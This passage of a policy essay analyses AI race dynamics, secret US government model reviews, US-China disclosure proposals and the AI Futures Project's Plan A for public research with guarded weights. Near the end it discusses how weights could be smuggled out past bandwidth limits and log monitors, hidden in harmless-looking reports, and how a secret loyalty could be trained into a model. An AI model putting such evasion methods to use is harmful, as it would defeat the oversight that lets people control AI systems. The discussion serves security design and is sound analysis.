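- The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of important systems can strengthen their defenses early.

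In the text, the 30 days are a period before the limited release to partners, which comes earlier than the public release, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe them as a period before public release.

Developers do not have to submit models, and the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement for developing, publishing or releasing them. It also does not limit research papers or require companies to report training runs. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing through the order, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the period is too short.

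A test limited to hacking leaves out other dangers. The definition would not cover a model that could do AI research on its own, the kind Aschenbrenner most feared losing, unless the model was also good at breaking into computers. However, a system that skilled at programming would probably be good at that too.

This is ordinary classification under the 2009 order. The government writes the tests and the assessments, so it can classify both even though a company owns the model. A company that wants to see classified results needs staff with clearances, and those people cannot publish what they learn. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to start arranging clearances. It found no penalty for staying out, but said companies that did so might be less likely to win government contracts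 or be chosen as trusted partners.

A presidential memorandum that followed on June 5 comes closer to Aschenbrenner's security proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense and intelligence officials to work with industry to protect data centers and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing and technical support, but the memorandum does not move private research into government facilities.

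### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for the voluntary review on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. A White House official said that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

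Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the evaluation framework and sent in edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on August 4 to go through the framework.

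On the day of the White House announcement, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials asking for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards the government used to restrict a model, which laws it relied on, who made the decision and how a company could appeal. They also asked whether officials would use export controls again against foreign nationals inside the country. An unclassified answer to these questions would not have revealed any test items.

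In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right also called for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they disclosed very little. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In early October, two more Democratic senators asked how much influence industry had had on the still-unpublished framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

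The best argument for withholding is that the review may help the government with hacking. A commentary in Semafor suggested that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could help it both attack and defend computer systems. Any government would want to keep that knowledge private. Secret tests are also harder to cheat on, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could use the questions to work out which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous.

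These are good reasons to classify the tests and the threshold, but much weaker reasons to withhold an unclassified document about procedure. The same commentary acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

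Secrecy also favors companies already involved in the process. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company cannot plan a release around a requirement it has not seen. The senators also worried that customers abroad may choose a Chinese model if they think an American one might become unavailable overnight without explanation. They noted in their letter that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown.

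Two weeks after the government cut off Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model widely in July, after the administration reportedly approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a program is not voluntary if companies have just seen the government cut off a competitor. Under unpublished rules, a president could also delay one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one political party early access, without anyone finding out.

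The article gives no evidence that officials have done either, and it acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the June shutdown makes the comparison with the NSA's review of cryptography papers less reassuring. A cryptographer in 1981 could ignore the agency's advice and publish, whereas an AI company that refuses a request in 2026 has to consider that the government can take its product off the market within hours.

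### The testing center's publications

The government also has a civilian testing center, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, which evaluates models and has published some of the results. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story.

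Members of both parties took the report seriously. In a U.S. Senate letter of June 26, 2026, the Republican Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department why it had reportedly blocked the center's assessments. Both letters rely on press reports, so neither is independent evidence of the instruction.

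The center's publications show that any pause was neither complete nor permanent. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and GLM-5.3, released on August 14. In July the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, a stronger claim than NIST's list supports.

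A narrower restriction would fit the evidence better, because all three assessments cover Chinese models and so do not show that the center may publish results for American ones. Khanna also cited reports that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan calls for such work. Another reason to doubt the center's independence is that, as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

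### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The term now covers ordinary AI as well as what Aschenbrenner and Bostrom meant by it. The testing center accordingly became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its mandate still includes leading unclassified evaluations.

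The order's reported provisions concern names and definitions, not secrecy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition. This provision is the most likely to matter later because, if Congress or an agency restricted "super intelligence" research, a definition as broad as the new label could cover almost the whole industry.

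On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump did not explain what powers it would have or who would oversee it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge does not give the task force any new authority to classify private research.

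### What a foreign government can learn from the review

Executive Order 14409 is public, so Chinese officials can read that the US government tests frontier models for hacking ability, that the NSA director decides which models are covered, and that the government may get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer's other partners do. OpenAI also announced that it had limited its June preview at the government's request, and Google disclosed in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

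A foreign government could estimate the secret threshold if developers always released covered models to trusted partners first and other models to everyone at once. Its experts could test each model after its public release and compare the two groups. The threshold would probably lie between the strongest model released to everyone at once and the weakest released to partners first. Voluntary participation makes this estimate less reliable, because a company may skip the review or delay a release for its own reasons.

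The official cannot find out how a model scored, or even whether the government tested it. If a model appears without an announcement, it may have fallen below the threshold, passed the review or never gone through it. A long delay might mean testers found something alarming, or only that the company was fixing a bug. The review therefore gives a rival little of the reassurance that test results could. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework forbids developers to share their models with foreign governments. Washington's allies need to know that, and so would anyone planning to exchange testing practices with China.

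The official also cannot tell what the government does with its early access. The Congressional Research Service describes the 30 days as time to probe a model for both offensive and defensive uses. A cautious Chinese official therefore has reason to fear that the NSA can use a new hacking tool for a month before anyone has defenses against it, even if an American official may see the review as a safety check. Publishing the unclassified framework might ease that fear a little if the framework limits what the NSA may do with a model during the review, but would confirm the fear if it contains no such limits.

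## The case for telling rivals more

A Chinese official who cannot find out what the NSA does with its early access to a model has to guess, and people responsible for a country's security tend to assume the more dangerous possibility. Supporters of disclosure think such guesses drive the race. A government that cannot see whether its rival has slowed down assumes it has not and speeds up, which gives the rival a reason to speed up too.

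The American atomic bomb project offers some evidence for telling rivals more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) traces part of the American rush to build the bomb to ignorance about Germany. It quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. However, it also notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so that knowledge did not slow the project down.

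In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Washington hurried to build its own. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with 40 American missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But by their figures the American arsenal had passed 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all of that growth came after Washington learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

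### A choice between pausing and racing

A simple game shows when fear of what a rival might be doing is enough to cause a race. Two states each decide whether to pause frontier AI development or race ahead, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one state, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 4 | −2 |
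| State races | 3 | 0 |

Both states do best if both pause. A state that races alone gains a lead but takes on more danger, since racing leaves less time for caution, alignment research and noticing signs of trouble, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. If both race, they run those risks and neither gains much of a lead. A state does worst if it pauses while its rival pulls ahead.

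Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. On average, pausing is worth 4(1 − p) − 2p, or 4 − 6p, and racing is worth 3(1 − p), or 3 − 3p. Pausing is therefore better only if p is below one third. A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pause expects 1 from pausing and 1.5 from racing, so it races. If disclosure lowers its estimate to 0.2, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so it pauses, even though neither state's goals have changed. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but there will be one whenever a state that knows its rival has paused would rather pause too.

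The rival makes the same calculation, so information has to flow in both directions. An American pause that Beijing cannot see does not make Beijing think the United States is less likely to race, and Washington, expecting Beijing to race, has little reason to keep pausing.

Rivals cannot rely on each other's promises to pause. A state that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 0 if its rival races, so it will promise to pause in order to keep its rival from racing. The rival needs evidence that would be hard to fake. Disclosure can also lead a state to race, if it was fairly confident of its rival's restraint and then learns of a large hidden training run.

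### When racing always pays

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects lasting military dominance, racing is worth 5 − 5p and pausing is still worth 4 − 6p. Racing is better by 1 + p, whatever the rival does. Even a state that is certain its rival has paused will race, so disclosure alone does not change its choice. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one an assurance game or a stag hunt.

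Much of the disagreement over disclosure is about which of these games states are playing. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would decide military competition, which suggests a prize well above 4. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of those who favor racing, and reject it. They argue that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains from winning, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a bleaker possibility, in which the winner gains a sizable advantage and any catastrophe falls on everyone. Under some conditions, the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because coming second is so bad that waiting loses its value.

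Officials act on the payoffs they believe in, and disclosure can change those beliefs too. If two governments share evidence that the most capable systems are hard to control, each may conclude that winning alone is worth 3 rather than 5. Such evidence could help even where news about the rival's plans would not.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing can also cause secrecy. A government that has decided to win will resist disclosure, so the states whose openness would most reassure their rivals may be the least willing to offer it.

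### The 2023 workshop on confidence-building

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants assumed that states know too little about one another's abilities and intentions, and that misjudgments have led to wars nobody wanted. They proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation for models, labels that trace AI-generated content to its source, joint exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

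One of their examples is the American cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis system first identified the plane as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged it to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and kept quiet. If even the people in charge can misunderstand a machine's output, a foreign government will find it harder still to know whether a machine's action was deliberate. Hotlines and incident reports address the fear of such misunderstandings, which is separate from the fear that a rival is racing.

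The workshop also considered how to reassure a rival without helping it. Shoker and colleagues treat performance research and safety research as separate, so states could cooperate on safety while keeping their performance methods secret. The two overlap more than this suggests, since reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both. Another of their ideas avoids this problem because it discloses procedures. A government could publish its minimum safety standards, or just name the officials who must approve a worrying capability. A rival would learn almost nothing from either about how a model works.

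The participants acknowledged several difficulties. Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's documentation, and adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Offers of shared data may not attract the United States and China, which already have plenty. A hotline fails if the other side refuses to answer, as the Chinese military did when the US defense secretary called during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023.

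Shoker and colleagues also acknowledge that uncertainty sometimes keeps the peace, because states often hesitate to escalate when they distrust their own intelligence about an adversary. Sensors that could find every submarine, for example, would expose the forces that guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack. The proceedings still conclude that accurate information generally favors stability.

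### American and Chinese proposals since 2025

Camp and Bachman (2025) wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* for Sandia National Laboratories when it was unclear whether the new Trump administration would talk to China about AI. They suggested official talks on military AI that would build on the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. They also wanted more scientists and engineers in Track 2 talks, the unofficial meetings where experts from both countries can discuss problems before their governments do.

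Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. That July, the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended keeping the dialogue modest. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly and explain how they test for and reduce dangers such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on a concession from the other. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, if at all, once the exchanges had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander blamed the failure of a 2024 meeting in Geneva partly on the mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials.

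This kind of exchange requires little of either government, so it has a good chance of continuing when relations are bad. It would make accidents less likely and might persuade both sides that winning alone is worth less than they thought, though neither government would learn from it whether the other was racing.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more concerned with emergencies. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for an attack and retaliate before learning the truth. Xiao proposes that agencies in each country first name emergency contact points. A joint technical group could then compare evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. As a recent example of the distrust these measures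 would have to overcome, Xiao cites a report by China's national vulnerability database of what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba's internal ban on the model. Xiao also admits that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape much of it.

In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao expects little mutual transparency soon about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities, but sees much more room for cooperation outside military matters. Frontier models are hard to classify as military or non-military, because a model that writes software for a bank may also be good at breaking into a power grid. The US government's classified test is meant to find models with that ability.

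Chinese leaders have called in general terms for coordination. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collects their statements. It quotes Xi's July 2026 call for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", and a 2025 warning by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang against reckless competition between countries. The statements show that Chinese officials are willing to talk about losing control of AI, but none commits China to telling another government about Chinese models.

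Some former American officials support talks for less cooperative reasons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu described the talks as a way to see where China is going with AI and how well it is doing. She also asked whether the United States wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may win over Americans who would reject any concession to China, but a Chinese delegation that expects its answers to help an attacker has good reason to say little.

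### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scheme that requires rivals to see each other's projects but assumes no goodwill between them. The scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, and finally launch missiles. The hope is that the threat alone will stop anyone from trying.

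The threat of sabotage works only if states can find a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from a data center that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. They also advise against burying or fortifying large data centers, because even a rumor of such work could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun. The guarded facilities Aschenbrenner proposes would signal such a bid.

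Sabotage changes the payoffs as well as the beliefs. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5, but the rival has a 40 percent chance of detecting the project and disabling it, which would leave the racer with 0. The expected value of racing alone falls to 3. If the other payoffs stay the same, pausing becomes worthwhile again for a state that trusts its rival to pause, which disclosure alone could not achieve.

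*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that states may not see each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. The United States might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm and fail to act. Chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress, as American officials discovered in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Spying to monitor a rival's project can also be used to steal its methods, which makes the rival more suspicious.

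Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They argue that an opaque and heavily fortified race would be worse because it would invite panic. They also expect the step from automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond.

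Hendrycks and colleagues are right that poor visibility is dangerous under any policy. But MAIM also makes mistakes more dangerous, since it encourages states to prepare attacks that they may launch on partial evidence. It also gives each state a reason to hide, because an inspector who confirms the location of its largest training run has also confirmed the best target. Hendrycks and colleagues regard that vulnerability as the source of stability, but a defense ministry would probably want to reduce it.

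### How knowing more can increase the danger

All these proposals assume that rivals behave more safely when they know more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that knowing more can make rivals behave less safely.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

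A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 minus its enmity toward that team. A team with enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

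The model compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for some sample values.

| Teams, enmity and µ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
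| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team must then assume it has an average chance of winning, and a team that may well be ahead has less reason to take risks. When teams know their own capability, a weak team expects to lose and cuts corners to catch up, while a strong one can be careful, so the likely winner is dangerous only if every team is weak.

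When all capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, where a team's safety level is also its chance of building a working AI. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A leader that did not know its rival was so close would have been more careful, unless it was weak itself.

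Armstrong and colleagues' results are more favorable to disclosure than their summary, which warns that more information about capabilities increases the danger. Governments cannot choose complete ignorance, because developers test their own models, so the practical choice is between private knowledge and full knowledge, the last two columns. In the third row, full knowledge is safer. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the formulas show that full knowledge is safer whenever µ is below about 1.67.

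Enmity also matters more than secrecy in the first two rows. Hiding capabilities from a bitter rival reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 33 percent, but halving the enmity while leaving everything visible reduces it to 23 percent. The paper notes that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If openness made two states less hostile, it could do more good than harm even in a race where knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous. We can't use the model to test this, because it holds enmity fixed.

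### Close races and decisive ones

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add it to a race between two states. Their number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a lead matters. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 wins is e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.2 in k gives state 1 a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20.

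This changes the conclusion about disclosure. In the main case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When luck plays a large part, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, so learning that they are close does less harm. Learning that they are far apart still helps, because it can persuade the weaker state not to take desperate risks. When small leads decide the race, fear of a close rival dominates, as in the earlier model. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, whatever the value of m.

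They illustrate the argument with four historical cases:

| What states knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race | The United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build missiles |
| Both capabilities | Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the space race began | Most states without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

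The cases illustrate the logic but are weak evidence for it. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast about missiles both date from October 1957, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was an intercontinental missile. The table therefore lists the same rivalry at the same moment twice, once as a small gap that everyone could see and once as a large gap that was hidden.

A large gap may not calm a bitter enemy either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a state that is behind delays using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work of this kind, a wider gap lowered the risk when enmity was low and raised it when enmity was high. A leader could try to make losing less painful. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology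 and the leader shares other discoveries in return. That requires the leader to disclose technical knowledge, which is much more than telling the rival who is ahead.

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high when the path to success is clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they began to put speed ahead of safety. DeepSeek's unexpected success in 2025 suggests that luck and ingenuity can still overcome a large disadvantage in resources. Automated AI research could raise m, because whoever automated it first might turn a lead of a few weeks into one that nobody could close. Exchanging information about capabilities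 could therefore be helpful now and dangerous near the end of the race. Bostrom takes a similar view of openness about technical methods.

### Capability, safety effort and intentions

The two race models and the pause-or-race game can all be right, because they concern different information. In the race models, only what states know about capability varies. Both sides always compete, so there is no pause to reveal, and each already knows how hostile the other is. In the pause-or-race game, states don't know what their rival intends to do, and capability is not modelled. So a finding that revealing test scores can be dangerous is not a reason to hide a pause.

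None of them shows what happens when a state can watch its rival's safety effort directly. Suppose two equally capable teams in Armstrong's model have enmity of 1. If both take complete precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that sees its rival doing this can lower its safety level to 0.99, win for certain and raise its expected payoff to 0.99. Its rival then has a reason to lower its safety level even further. Seeing the other side's precautions helps only if the two have agreed to maintain them and can respond to cheating before the race is over.

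Real disclosures often mix information about intentions with information about capability. Anthropic's announcement of its training delay in November 2026 also included an estimate of the American lead over China. The delay might have made Beijing a little less afraid of a race, but both sides could see from the estimate that the race was close.

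## The case for publishing research while guarding model weights

Governments would have fewer decisions to make about what to tell their rivals if nearly all AI research were public. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, proposes this. Anyone could read the algorithms, code and experimental results behind frontier models, but the weights would stay inside guarded data centers. *AI 2040* calls its proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

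### A deal that neither side takes on trust

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government can check how the other uses its AI chips, so neither has to believe the other's promises. Each can also destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own as a result, an arrangement that resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The AI companies stay private, but regulators limit how fast they may improve their algorithms.

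No such deal is close. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged in September that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, though the two presidents might cooperate on the worst dangers. Without such a deal, a country that published its methods would give them to its rival and might learn nothing in return.

Plan A sets three conditions for transparency rules. Both governments must be able to verify the slowdown. The weights must be safe from state attackers, because a leak would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. And the public must keep its access to frontier models, since people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

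### Four regimes

The AI Futures Project compares four regimes, and estimates for three of them how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects.

| Regime | What leaves the research data center | Who sees the research | Public scrutiny of safety | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and results. Weights go only to guarded data centers that serve customers | Anyone | Well informed | About 67% |
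| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, weights for the customer data centers, and the researchers when they go home | Researchers, plus American and Chinese auditors | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights for the customer data centers | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | None | About 14% |
| Halt to compute-intensive research | Nothing, since there is no large-scale research | Nobody. Inspectors check declared chips | No new models to assess | No estimate |

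Under filtered transparency, both governments must approve each report before it is released. Depending on how much is redacted, the public would learn anywhere from nearly as much as under total transparency to nearly as little as under algorithmic security.

Protecting algorithms requires stricter controls than protecting weights, because people can memorize methods. Researchers and auditors would be barred from leaving the site or sending messages out. Even written reports are a risk, since someone could hide pieces of the weights in them. Officials outside would therefore have to trust auditors who could tell them almost nothing.

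The halt is part of a separate plan and resembles MIRI's proposed agreement to stop developing superintelligence. Governments could enforce it without seeing anyone's algorithms. The AI Futures Project takes it seriously as an alternative but expects such a deal to break down eventually.

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the group says it has no security expertise and would welcome forecasts from people who have it. The percentages depend on how much progress comes from each kind of improvement. A new model design or training algorithm fits in a short paper and spreads easily. Large datasets, big collections of practice tasks and methods that work only on particular hardware are much harder to pass on. This is why the group estimates that about a third of progress does not spread even when nearly all research is public.

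If the guesses are right, filtered transparency gives up a good deal of public scrutiny but reduces leaks by only 20 percentage points, because researchers still go home knowing the methods. Confining the researchers reduces leaks by another 33 points.

### How research gets out while weights stay in

Plan A has two kinds of data centers. Inference data centers run approved models for customers, and only the models' verified outputs leave. Research data centers hold the training runs and experiments. Several companies keep their facilities on one campus, where American and Chinese monitors make sure each company logs what it does.

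The logs go into two internal databases. The opaque database holds the weights, some of the training data and settings, and the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. No human, not even the company's own researchers, can look inside it. The transparent database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning models write out before they answer.

A third database is open to the public and records everything that enters or leaves the research data center. Outsiders can have an AI model search the transparent internal database and write a report about a line of research, which also becomes public. They can also buy computing time and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as company researchers. They can watch the loss curves during training.

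A limit on outgoing data of about one megabyte a second stops people from sending out the weights. Users bid for this bandwidth at auction. A megabyte holds roughly the text of a long novel, so the limit leaves ample room for papers and code. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or two million megabytes, and would take about 23 days to send.

The limit therefore delays a theft without preventing it. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte per number would need less than six days. Over a year the channel can carry more than 31 terabytes. But a thief who used its full capacity would crowd out every other bidder and leave a complete copy in the public database. One who used only one percent to avoid notice would need more than six years to copy the uncompressed model, which would be long out of date by then. Security depends on people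 spotting entries in the logs that do not belong.

Publishing the logs also helps a thief who hides weights in harmless-looking reports. The thief needs no accomplice inside, because anyone can read the reports in the public database, and nobody can tell which reader is collecting the hidden parts. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a footnote in the plan acknowledges a similar trick, in which a cheater conceals research in the monitored output. The reader asked for a measured upper bound on how much hidden information the channels could carry, which the plan lacks. The limit also does not cover the fast connection that carries finished weights to the inference data centers, so that route needs its own protection.

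### Code, data and weights

The plan calls for publishing everything except the model itself. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reply to one of the plan's critics, gives two reasons. First, anyone who has a finished model can train away its refusals with little computing power, while someone who has only the code must pay for a whole training run. Second, people can learn from the code and data how a model came to behave as it does, but nobody can yet interpret the numbers that make up its weights.

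Commenters disputed the second reason. One said that researchers have more techniques for examining weights than for predicting a model's behavior from its code and data. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, makes up a growing share of training, so the original data explains less and less of the model's behavior. One author then conceded that most of the training data would sit in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it in full.

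That concession weakens one of the plan's main promises, that nobody could secretly train a model to serve a company or government against its users. Such a loyalty could be hidden in the data. Outsiders could still run experiments on the model to look for it, though they would have to know what to test.

### Better rules and more people to check them

The AI Futures Project favors publishing research mainly because it would help governments regulate AI better. Under the deal, officials must decide which training methods to ban and whether a company's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe, is sound. If the research is secret, the experts with the latest information all work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Rival companies could check one another's work, but they share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules. If the research is public, anyone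 can check it for mistakes, and a court can judge whether a regulator treated a company fairly.

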